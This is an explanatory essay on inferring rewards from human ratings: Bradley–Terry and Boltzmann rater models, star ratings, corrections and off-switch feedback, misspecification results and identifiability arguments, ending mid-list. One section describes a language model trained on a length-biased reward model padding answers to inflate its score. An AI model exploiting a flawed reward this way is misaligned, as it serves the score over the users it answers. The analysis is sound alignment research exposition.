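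Another justification assumes we know little about the rater. Jeon and colleagues take up Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of the many patterns of choice with that shortfall, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability, so it adds the fewest assumptions. A bigger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. Brian Ziebart and colleagues had already used the same principle in 2008 to infer rewards from whole courses of action, such as drivers' routes. They called the method *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, where inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour. Luce doubted that entropy arguments belonged in the study of choice.

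These derivations show that several sets of assumptions lead to the same convenient formula, but they are not evidence about real raters. They all assume that errors do not systematically favour one answer, which is false in the bean stew example.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula came to be used to train modern AI systems largely through work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed better behaviour. The contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. With about an hour of this feedback, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose scoring rule is hard to write by hand. Ouyang and colleagues later trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons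 of text in much the same way.

The fitting works by giving the reward model a penalty, or *loss*, for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The formula leaves out β, which is the same as setting it to 1. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other choice, so a surprising rating has a large effect and an expected one has almost none.

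If many raters compare the same pair and 75% choose A, the loss is smallest when σ(Δ) is 0.75, which makes the gap Δ about 1.1. If all of them choose A, a larger gap always reduces the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Christiano and colleagues limited this kind of overfitting by penalising extreme parameter values in the network and by checking its predictions against comparisons they had held back.

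In practice, a reward model may be trained on a given pair only once. It can still learn, because answers share features. A comparison between two bean recipes affects the scores of other recipes with similar wording, including ones nobody has rated.

The contractors could also say that two clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted the first response as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. They dropped comparisons with the second response from the data, though the finished reward model still gives both clips a score.

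Comparisons also do not determine the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero. Chatbot raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point could be different for every prompt. If a reward model gives a goldfish poem 3 and a bean recipe 1, the poem does not necessarily serve its reader better than the recipe serves the cook.

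### Scores and thumbs

People also rate answers one at a time, with stars or a thumbs-up. A developer who trains a reward model to predict the number of stars assumes that the step from one star to two is worth as much as the step from four to five.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid this assumption with a *cumulative-logit* model. The rater forms an impression of an answer, which is its latent reward plus a random error. A set of *thresholds* (ψ) divides the range of possible impressions into bands, one for each rating, and the rater reports the band in which the impression falls. The probability of a rating of k is then

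P(k) = σ(ψₖ − r) − σ(ψₖ₋₁ − r)

The first term is the chance that the impression falls below the top of the band, and the second is the chance that it falls below the bottom. The lowest rating has no bottom threshold and the highest has no top one.

Suppose the four thresholds separating ratings of one to five stars are −3, −1.5, 0 and 2. An answer with a latent reward of 1 is in the middle of the four-star band. It gets four stars 46% of the time, five stars 27%, three stars 19%, and one or two stars 8%. An answer with a reward of 3 gets five stars 73% of the time. The bands are uneven, as they can be for real people, and Baur and colleagues' system learns the thresholds along with the rewards. A strict rater would have higher thresholds than a generous one. As with comparisons, raising all the rewards and thresholds by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

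A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a two-point scale with a single threshold, so the probability of a thumbs-up is σ(r − ψ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the answer compared with a fixed alternative whose reward is ψ. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this alternative might be what the person expected. They cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they model a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over what the agent did. If chatbot users do the same, a thumbs-up means that an answer was better than expected, and a user with low expectations may give one to a poor answer.

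### How much three votes are worth

Minimizing the loss gives one best-fitting set of rewards. If we combine the same rater model with a prior, we can also estimate how confident we should be in those rewards.

Suppose answer A is either better or worse than answer B by 1, and both are equally likely at the start. At β = 1, a rater votes for A 73% of the time if it is better and 27% of the time if it is worse. One vote for A therefore raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 73%, which multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7.

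Three independent votes for A multiply the odds by 2.7 three times, bringing the odds to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the raters are much less consistent, with β = 0.2, each vote multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and three votes bring the probability to 65%. It would take 15 unanimous votes from these raters to reach 95%.

A vote for B divides the odds by the same factor, so only the margin matters. The probability is 73% after two votes to one, and also after ten votes to nine. The second result looks odd because the example allows only gaps of 1 and −1. With a prior that allowed smaller gaps, ten votes to nine would mostly be evidence that the gap is close to zero, meaning the answers are about equally good.

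Multiplying the odds once per vote is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true rewards. Jeon and colleagues state this condition when they combine several pieces of feedback. If the three raters share one source of error completely, for example because they all voted according to the same colleague's opinion without reading the answers, they will always agree. The second and third votes then add nothing to the first, and the probability that A is better is 73% rather than 95%.

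Errors that raters share only some of the time also weaken the evidence a lot. If there is a 50% chance that the three raters relied on the same colleague, and they otherwise judged independently, three votes for A give a probability of about 80%. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks because we would also expect it from raters who copied.

### Corrections and off switches

People give feedback in many ways besides rating things. Jeon and colleagues call a piece of feedback a *reward-rational choice* if we can model it using three ingredients:

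- a *choice set*, which contains everything the person could have done
- a *grounding*, which maps each of those options to an outcome that has a reward
- a value of β.

The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of what the person did, using the reward of each option's outcome instead of the reward of the option itself.

For a comparison, the choice set is the two answers on the screen. Each answer is its own outcome, so the grounding maps it to itself, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

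A correction is harder to model because it has no reward of its own. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm to one side. The choice set is every push the owner could have given. The grounding maps a push to a path for the arm, which is the original path smoothly bent to pass through the place where the owner pushed it. The push is evidence that this path is better than the paths other pushes would have produced.

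*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version in which the only options are the corrected path and the original. The difference would also matter if a user rewrote the opening of a letter drafted by a chatbot. The simpler version would treat the new opening as better than the old one. The fuller version would treat it as better than all the other openings the user might have written, which is a much stronger conclusion and requires a guess about what those openings were.

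When a person can switch a robot off, their choice set has two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. If they press it, the robot stays where it is. If they do nothing, the robot carries on with whatever it was about to do. Suppose that staying put has a reward of 0 and β is 1. If carrying on would have a reward of −3, the person presses the button 95% of the time. If carrying on would have a reward of 1, they press it 27% of the time. A robot that initially considered these two rewards equally likely should conclude, once someone switches it off, that there is a 78% chance that carrying on would have had a reward of −3.

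Doing nothing is informative too. In the same example, if the person leaves the robot running, the probability that its plan was fine rises to 94%. But this depends on the person having watched the robot and been able to reach the button. The next section covers mistakes about what people could have chosen, among other faults. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person gives is itself a choice. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm has probably seen a problem that a nudge would not fix.

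Putting different kinds of feedback into one formula makes them comparable. Larian and colleagues studied how much each kind narrows down the possible rewards in small simulated worlds, assuming people make no errors. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations of the right behaviour narrowed the rewards down most, because one demonstration implies that the chosen path is better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can compare any two paths.

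Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed amount of noise is wrong. Their system learned simple grid-world tasks from comparisons, demonstrations, star ratings and stop signals together. When they made one kind of feedback noisier or less well calibrated than the system assumed, it generally kept at least 90% of its performance. Demonstrations were the exception, and when they were noisier than assumed, performance fell to between 38% and 50% of its former level. Baur and colleagues simulated all of the feedback, so the parts of the rater model they did not deliberately corrupt were exactly right, which would not be true with real people.

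### A single β only changes the units

If a model of comparisons uses one constant β, estimating β well does not let a developer correct for raters' mistakes.

The probability of choosing A depends only on the product βΔ. Suppose 88% of raters prefer A, which makes βΔ equal to 2. This fits a rater with β = 1 and a reward gap of 2, a careless rater with β = 0.5 and a gap of 4, and a careful one with β = 2 and a gap of 1 equally well. Halving β and doubling all the rewards leaves the prediction for every pair the same.

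Doubling all the rewards only changes the unit, like switching from metres to half-metres. The best answer is still the best, and an accurate warning is still worth the same number of friendly sentences, so a chatbot trained purely to maximise the reward would behave identically. In practice, training also penalises a chatbot for moving away from its starting point, and doubled rewards would more easily outweigh that penalty. A developer can undo this by doubling the penalty too.

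In the three-vote example, changing β lowered the probability from 95% to 65% because the example fixed the size of the gap at 1 in advance. If something other than the ratings sets the scale of the rewards, β determines how quickly we should become confident. The relative size of two βs also matters when one rater or kind of feedback is noisier than another, or when some questions are harder than others. But a single β that applies to every comparison cannot change which of two answers the fitted model ranks higher.

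### Predicting raters and inferring their interest

Christiano and colleagues describe their reward estimate as a "preference-predictor" by treating the reward as a hidden factor that explains people's judgements. A developer who wants to predict raters' judgements can use the same code as one who wants to infer the raters' interest, and under the Bradley–Terry model both get the same reward model.

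They get the same result because a Boltzmann-rational rater is never wrong more often than right. If B has the higher reward, the probability of choosing A, σ(βΔ), is below 50%, so the model rules out any case where B is better but most raters choose A. Hamilton and colleagues show that when every item has its own strength, the best-fitting strengths make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. An answer that won often because it was good would therefore get the same credit as one with the same record that won by hiding its mistakes well.

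The two aims part only when the rater model contains an error that the reward is not allowed to absorb. Suppose 80% of raters choose the fluent, dangerous bean recipe (A) over the safe one (B). We could add a term b for the extra pull that fluency has on raters, so that

P(A over B) = σ(Δ + b)

To match the 80%, Δ + b has to be 1.39. How much of that is reward depends on how much we assign to b.

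| Assumed pull of fluency (b) | Fitted reward gap (Δ) | Predicted share choosing A | Recipe with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | A |
| 1 | 0.39 | 80% | A |
| 2 | −0.61 | 80% | B |

All three versions predict the raters' choices on this pair perfectly, so a developer who only wants to predict what raters will click can use the total, Δ + b. To serve the cook, the developer should train the chatbot on Δ alone, which requires deciding whether b is closer to 1 or to 2. Some of fluency's effect on ratings is justified, because a clear recipe is easier to follow, so b should include only the part that makes raters overlook or forgive a fault they would care about.

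Christiano and colleagues included one such error in their model. They assumed that people answer at random on 10% of comparisons, because a person may hit the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward gap Δ grows. With random answers included, the probability of choosing A is 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%.

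This error favours neither answer, so it cannot turn a majority for A into a higher reward for B. It can still change how the reward model trades one quality against another. Suppose 94% of raters prefer an answer with a factual error corrected, and 77% prefer one with a warmer opening. The plain formula gives reward gaps of 2.75 and 1.21, so if rewards add up, three improvements worth as much as the warmer opening outweigh the correction. If we assume that some of the raters' answers are random, the same percentages give gaps of 4.49 and 1.39, and the correction outweighs the three improvements.

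In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano argues that even with a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, and unlimited computing power to study it, nobody knows how to extract what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of the person would let a machine imitate them, mistakes included. Doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of those errors "the main affair".

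Owain Evans and a co-author make a related point about inverse reinforcement learning, where the observed signal is what someone does and the preferences behind it are hidden. Machine learning is good at predicting the observed signal, but this gives less assurance that it has inferred the preferences correctly. Most tests of reward models on held-back comparisons measure only *prediction accuracy*, which is how well a model predicts the observed signal. All three versions in the table would get the same score on such a test.

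Most error models in use are simple. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) finds that models of how people infer one another's goals mostly treat mistakes as Boltzmann noise in a person's actions, and pay little attention to mistaken plans or goals. The bean stew rater meant to click on A and would do so again tomorrow, so their mistake isn't noise in this sense.

Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. Much of what chatbots do may be like this. If raters compare two summaries of a short article they have just read, their errors may well be close to random, and then the majority's choice is a good guide to the better summary. Christiano is more pessimistic about complicated decisions such as designing a city. He suspects that describing all the ways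 people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely. He also points out that the usual standard for improving a model is to make its predictions more accurate, which doesn't help separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

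## What goes wrong when the model of the rater is wrong?

Suppose raters compare a long answer with a short one. The long answer is worse, with a latent reward 0.5 lower, but all the raters judge as if its length added 1 to that reward. With β at 1, the log-odds of choosing the long answer are −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so 62% of raters choose it.

A learner that uses the plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for length, so it fits a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of the long answer when the true gap is 0.5 against it. A mismatch like this between the assumed rater model and how raters really judge is called *misspecification*.

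More data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that the long answer is better by 0.5 and that it is worse by 0.5. After ten votes that split six to four for the long answer, the probability that the long answer is better rises to 73%. After 100 votes that split 62 to 38, the odds are about 160,000 to one. The learner can't detect the error from these votes, because a long answer that really was better by 0.5 would also win 62% of them.

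The length bonus flips the ranking only when the long answer is worse by less than 1. If it is worse by 2, only 27% of raters choose it, so the learner ranks the pair correctly but halves the gap. But a language model trained on the learned reward will tend to produce long answers that are slightly worse and still score higher. Suppose the bonus is 1 for every extra hundred words, and each hundred words of padding makes an answer worse by 0.5. The reward model then adds 0.5 to the score for every hundred words of padding, so training keeps lengthening the answers until the penalty for moving away from the starting point stops it.

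### Options that the person never saw

A learner can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop stocks two packs, but the shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and contains fewer peanuts. The robot assumes that the shopper considered both, so it concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

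Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in small simulated grids, where a traveller tries to reach a goal and loses reward for crossing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited choice set, and a robot inferred the rewards from that path while assuming a different set. The researchers then measured how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had assumed the right set.

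The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the robot often behaved as well as it would have without the error. When the person could demonstrate the best path, the average loss was also close to zero. When the person could not, but the robot's set of paths it assumed were available to them wrongly included the best one, the average loss was 0.23 if the set also included everything the person could have done, and 2.06 if it included only some of it. The largest single loss was 24.7.

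In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, the person chose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The set of paths the robot assumed the person could choose from left out the rejected path and included several shorter paths with less lava. The person's choice was the worst path in that set, so the robot inferred that they wanted a long path through as much lava as possible.

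Some errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would give the same feedback from either the real set of options or the one the robot assumes, and if the two sets are just as likely to be swapped. They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the worst case less likely, but assuming too many options was the robot's mistake about the peanuts. Most of their choice sets were random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In one more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that they had rejected it, which led to a loss of 0.67.

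These experiments used demonstrations, but such errors can also occur with comparisons. The choice set is then just the options being compared, and an app can record those options wrongly. Suppose an app offers four answers with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but only the last two fit on the screen. At β = 1, users who never scroll pick the answer worth 1 about 73% of the time, though they would pick it only 9% of the time if they had seen all four. If the app logs each click as a choice among four, the learner ranks the two best answers last, because nobody picks them. If the log also omits the answer worth 0, every comparison the learner draws from a click on the answer worth 1 ranks a worse answer above a better one, as in the lava example.

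Users who never notice the thumbs-down button cause a similar problem if the learner treats their silence as approval.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

Even with the right options, a learner may assume the wrong quantity when modelling what people judge. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot on people's choices between short video clips, assuming that people favour the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total reward the robot earns in the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge by *regret*, how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done from where it started.

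Suppose a robot is ten steps from a door and loses 1 for every step it takes until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both, so a model based on partial return predicts that raters will split evenly. But the robot in the second clip ends up twelve steps from the door, while the other is only eight steps away. If chance plays no part,

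regret = value at the start − (reward earned in the clip + value at the end)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn from there. The regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second. At β = 1, people who judge by regret choose the first clip 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar example, with two clips that both total −2, and its authors suspect that readers will share the preference for less regret.

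People's choices support this. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than partial return, and that using it led to better learned rewards. They left tests with deep learning to future work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, it learns *advantages* instead of rewards. An advantage measures how much worse a step is than the best step available. In the corridor, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A robot that maximises these numbers still walks to the door, so the mistake does no harm at first. Suppose someone then opens a nearer door behind the robot. Turning round now gives a higher total reward, because the new door takes fewer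 steps to reach, but the learned value of every step in that direction is still −2.

For ordinary chatbot ratings, this distinction mostly disappears. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that the regret model reduces to partial return when two clips start in the same place, both run to the end, and involve no randomness. Two complete answers to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* also reports that the main method of training language models on preferences can be derived from either preference model.

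A wrong model of the rater could matter more in conversations that continue after the rated response. Suppose someone wants a bean stew recipe, and the chatbot first asks whether the beans are tinned or dried. The question doesn't give the user a recipe yet, but it makes a suitable one more likely. Some raters will give credit for that, and others will judge only the response itself. A learner that mistakes one kind of rater for the other will misestimate how useful clarifying questions are.

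### Many raters treated as one

A reward model usually learns from many people's ratings but fits one score to each answer, as if a single rater had made every choice. Suppose 100 people compare three bean stew recipes. Recipe A is short and skips the hard boiling, B includes the boiling, and C also includes it but rambles. Sixty people have tinned beans and prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 have dried beans and prefer B to C and C to A, because A could poison them. Everyone chooses correctly for their own dinner, but the reward model has no information about who has which beans. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call this missing information *hidden context*.

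The table gives the share of people who prefer each recipe to each of the others.

| Recipe | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the recipes by their total wins. It therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

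Siththaranjan and his co-authors show that this ranking matches the *Borda count*, an election method in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Here B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40.

B is probably the right recipe to give someone when we don't know which beans they have, since it takes people with tinned beans only ten extra minutes. But the reward model ranked B first because the comparisons happened to include C, which nobody prefers to B, and not because it weighed ten minutes against food poisoning. Without C, A wins the vote 60 to 40, and the reward model ranks A, the dangerous recipe, first. A developer who compares whatever answers a language model produced may have little idea which of these situations they are in.

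Developers can also introduce hidden context. If they instruct some raters to reward helpfulness and others to reward caution, pooling the votes has the same effect. Better raters wouldn't fix the problem, because nobody in the recipe example made a mistake.

### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct reward?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. It therefore matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Most research on this concerns demonstrations, so applying its results to ratings requires some care.

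To say that a model is nearly correct, we need a measure of how wrong it is. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each choice, q is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all the choices. D is zero when the model is exactly right. In the length example, 62% of raters choose the long answer, but the plain model would predict 38% if it had the true rewards. So D = 0.62 log(0.62/0.38) + 0.38 log(0.38/0.62) ≈ 0.12.

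Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any limit on the divergence between the model and the person, however small, and for any demonstrations, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half of the largest error possible.

The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. It uses a hypothetical person with a quirk. If their true reward has one particular value, they are unusually likely to take actions within a tiny margin of those in the dataset. The margins can be as narrow as we like, so the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour and D stays small. But all of the data falls inside the margins, so a learner that doesn't know about the quirk attributes those actions to a quite different reward.

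Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk has to match the dataset. It also doesn't carry over directly to ratings, because a choice between two answers has no narrow margins to exploit, but a milder version does when raters nearly all agree. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 9.2, so that one rater in 10,000 should choose the worse one. If misclicks raise that to one in 1,000, the learner fits a gap of 6.9. The divergence is only 0.0014, but the fitted gap is a quarter smaller than the true one.

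The good news is a second theorem, which limits the error under an extra assumption:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Halving the divergence halves this limit, so improving the rater model also improves the guarantee. The average is over the situations the person encounters, and c is a positive number that comes from the assumption.

That assumption is *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of the probability of something the person did against the reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c, so it cannot have flat stretches or two separate peaks. This must hold for both the real person and the assumed model. Hong and colleagues give the example that someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. The quirky person in the first proof breaks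 the assumption, and so does a simple puzzle on a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when the reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

We can check the theorem against the length example. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 when two answers are equally good and approaches zero as the gap grows. If we know in advance that the gap is between −0.5 and 0.5, then c is about 0.15 once we allow for the raters' length bonus. The theorem then limits the expected squared error to 2/0.15 × 0.12 = 1.6. The actual squared error is 1, because the learner's gap is 0.5 instead of −0.5. The error is within the bound even though the learner ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

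The guarantee also weakens quickly when we know less about the gap. If the gap could be anywhere from −3 to 3, c falls below 0.02 and the limit rises above 12. If it could be any size at all, c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid worlds, where they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip off course. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from how people flew. Ten real players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers modelled these players from their recorded flights, then gradually moved the learner's assumptions from near-perfect piloting towards that model. The inferred location became steadily more accurate, and no small modelling error caused a disastrous mistake.

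This is reassuring, but each task had only one unknown number, and the researchers knew its true value. A chatbot's reward model has to learn how raters weigh many qualities at once. Hong and colleagues also measure only the error in the reward. They don't measure how badly an AI system would behave if it acted on that reward, because some environments greatly amplify small errors. Training a language model against a reward model may be such an environment, since training favours answers with inflated scores.

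### Why some small errors matter a lot

A learned reward can be numerically close to the true one and still rank things wrongly, so Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the learned reward puts every possible *policy*, or rule for acting, in the right order. They find that a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice gets the order right if its only mistake is the value of β, which agrees with the earlier point that a single β only changes the units. Any other mistake can make the order wrong.

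The standard is easier to meet if the learner only has to get the best policy right. Then it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But if the learner assumes the person always chooses perfectly, any departure from that model can lead it to the wrong policy.

For ratings of a single pair, the corresponding condition is that most raters choose the better answer, which they do not in the length example. With more than two answers, that condition is not enough. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority is right every time, with 51% choosing A over B, 51% choosing A over C, and 99% choosing B over C. B gets the most votes in total, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The theorem does not apply here because it relies on finding a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour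 exactly, and no set of scores, one for each answer, can reproduce these votes.

The most worrying results concern how people value the future. A *discount factor* (γ) is how much reward one step from now counts relative to reward now. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a learner may infer a reward nearly unrelated to the true one, however small its error in γ. The paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards order all policies the same way, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they order them in opposite ways. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a learner with nearly the right γ would learn nearly the right ordering.

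This happens because we can change a reward without changing behaviour. We can assign every situation an arbitrary number, Φ, and whenever the person moves from one situation to another, add γ times the new situation's Φ to the reward and subtract the old situation's Φ. Over a whole course of action, the later additions and subtractions cancel, so the person has no reason to act differently, and an observer cannot tell whether the reward includes the extra terms.

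But the terms cancel only for the right γ. Suppose the person's γ is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. If a situation has a Φ of 1,000, then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 is left over each time the person enters it. If ordinary rewards are around 1, the leftover amount is about ten times as large. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about *dynamics*, the rules for where each action leads.

These results seem to conflict with the work of Hong and colleagues, who show that an error in γ causes a divergence at most proportional to the error, but that limit can be very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.9 for the person, it allows a divergence of 1,200, which is 10,000 times the divergence in the length example. To conclude that the error in the reward is small, they also assume strong log-concavity and a single best-fitting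 reward. The second assumption excludes the alternative rewards that cause the problem in the γ example.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward, and that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and largely unexamined. They also criticise squared error, because multiplying every reward by 100 makes it huge without changing any rankings, while reversing a set of tiny rewards reverses every ranking and produces almost no squared error. The length example supports this criticism, because its ranking was wrong even though its squared error was within the limit.

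On the other hand, their theorems describe the worst case. One peculiar reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the learner would never choose it. A learner that prefers simple rewards is unlikely to choose a Φ of 1,000, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results. The gradual changes that Hong and colleagues saw in their experiments suggest that the worst cases may be rare, at least in simple tasks.

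The argument about Φ applies to ratings only where there is a sequence of steps over which the terms can cancel. It doesn't affect a reward model that gives one score to each complete answer, though it could affect one that learns from ratings of parts of a long task. But raters do have their own discount factors and beliefs about dynamics. The bean stew rater was wrong about what a slow cooker does to the toxin, and a user who enjoys flattery may give too little weight to its later effects. If a learner assumes that such raters foresaw and accepted these consequences, it will include their mistakes in the reward it learns.

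Skalse and Abate also prove a more general result about small changes in behaviour, which has a clear parallel in ratings. Under the Boltzmann model, a very weak preference and its opposite both produce nearly random choices, so a slight bias can make one look like the other. If 49% of raters choose answer A, a bias of only 0.08 in the log-odds raises that to 51%. This reversal does no harm if the two answers are almost equally good. But raters who barely read the answers also split almost evenly, even when a great deal depends on which answer is better.

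### Learning from irrational people

Mistakes don't always make people's behaviour less informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational people, including short-sighted, over-optimistic and loss-averse ones. The learner had an exact model of each bias, including its strength. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did, provided the bias had a suitable strength and the learner had enough data.

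One of their examples is a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about their reward. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges. In a test with four possible rewards, watching the most short-sighted drivers removed about half of the learner's uncertainty, while watching the most far-sighted removed less than 1%.

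Raters who never make mistakes all choose the better answer, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so we can learn from their votes which answer is better but not by how much. Boltzmann-rational raters with a β of 1 choose the better answer 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of noise can make behaviour arbitrarily more informative than perfect choice when there are two actions to choose between.

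The benefit depends on knowing what mistakes people make. When the learner assumed Boltzmann noise and the simulated people had a different bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Chan and colleagues measured this with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the truth, so higher is worse. In the length example, the learner starts by assigning the truth a probability of 50%, a log loss of 0.69. After 100 votes, it assigns the truth a probability of about 1 in 160,000, a log loss of 12.

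A rough model of the bias is often enough to avoid this. In many of the simulations, a learner that was given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner could do better even if it assumed one form of short-sightedness when the person had another.

In the length example, a rough correction can work. Suppose the learner assumes a length bonus of 0.6 when it is really 1. It subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of 0.5 and gets a gap of −0.1, which understates how much better the short answer is but ranks the pair correctly. If the learner overcorrects by assuming a bonus of 2, it will wrongly reject long answers that are better by less than 1, which is as large an error as making no correction. Any assumed bonus between 0 and 2 is better than none.

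A developer would still need some way to estimate the bonus. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they could not have checked whether the learner had inferred a real person's reward correctly. They would have needed to know that reward already, and any method of finding it out would have relied on its own assumptions about the person's biases.

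## Can ratings alone show where raters err?

As the earlier examples showed, the same votes fit several combinations of length bonus and reward gap, so the votes alone don't determine the bonus. Ratings of more pairs could show that people generally favour long answers, but not whether they are right to, because long answers might be more useful.

Even unlimited ratings wouldn't show how much of the long answer's lead is reward and how much is error. This is a problem of *identification*, which concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an unknown quantity.

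### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skills, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy:

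π = p(R)

For ratings, the policy is what the rater would choose from every possible pair of answers, and the planner is the rater model.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the learner, in which it already knows the whole policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

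So even a complete record of a rater's choices rules out no reward function. This ambiguity remains however many environments we observe. Some other ambiguities about rewards disappear if we watch a perfectly rational person in enough environments, and some are harmless, like the choice of units. A cautious system can't hedge against this ambiguity either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible loss.

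They describe three absurd pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour exactly. Here is how each would explain the rater who picked the dangerous bean recipe:

- **The rater wants nothing.** Every outcome has a reward of 0, and the planner outputs the rater's choices regardless.
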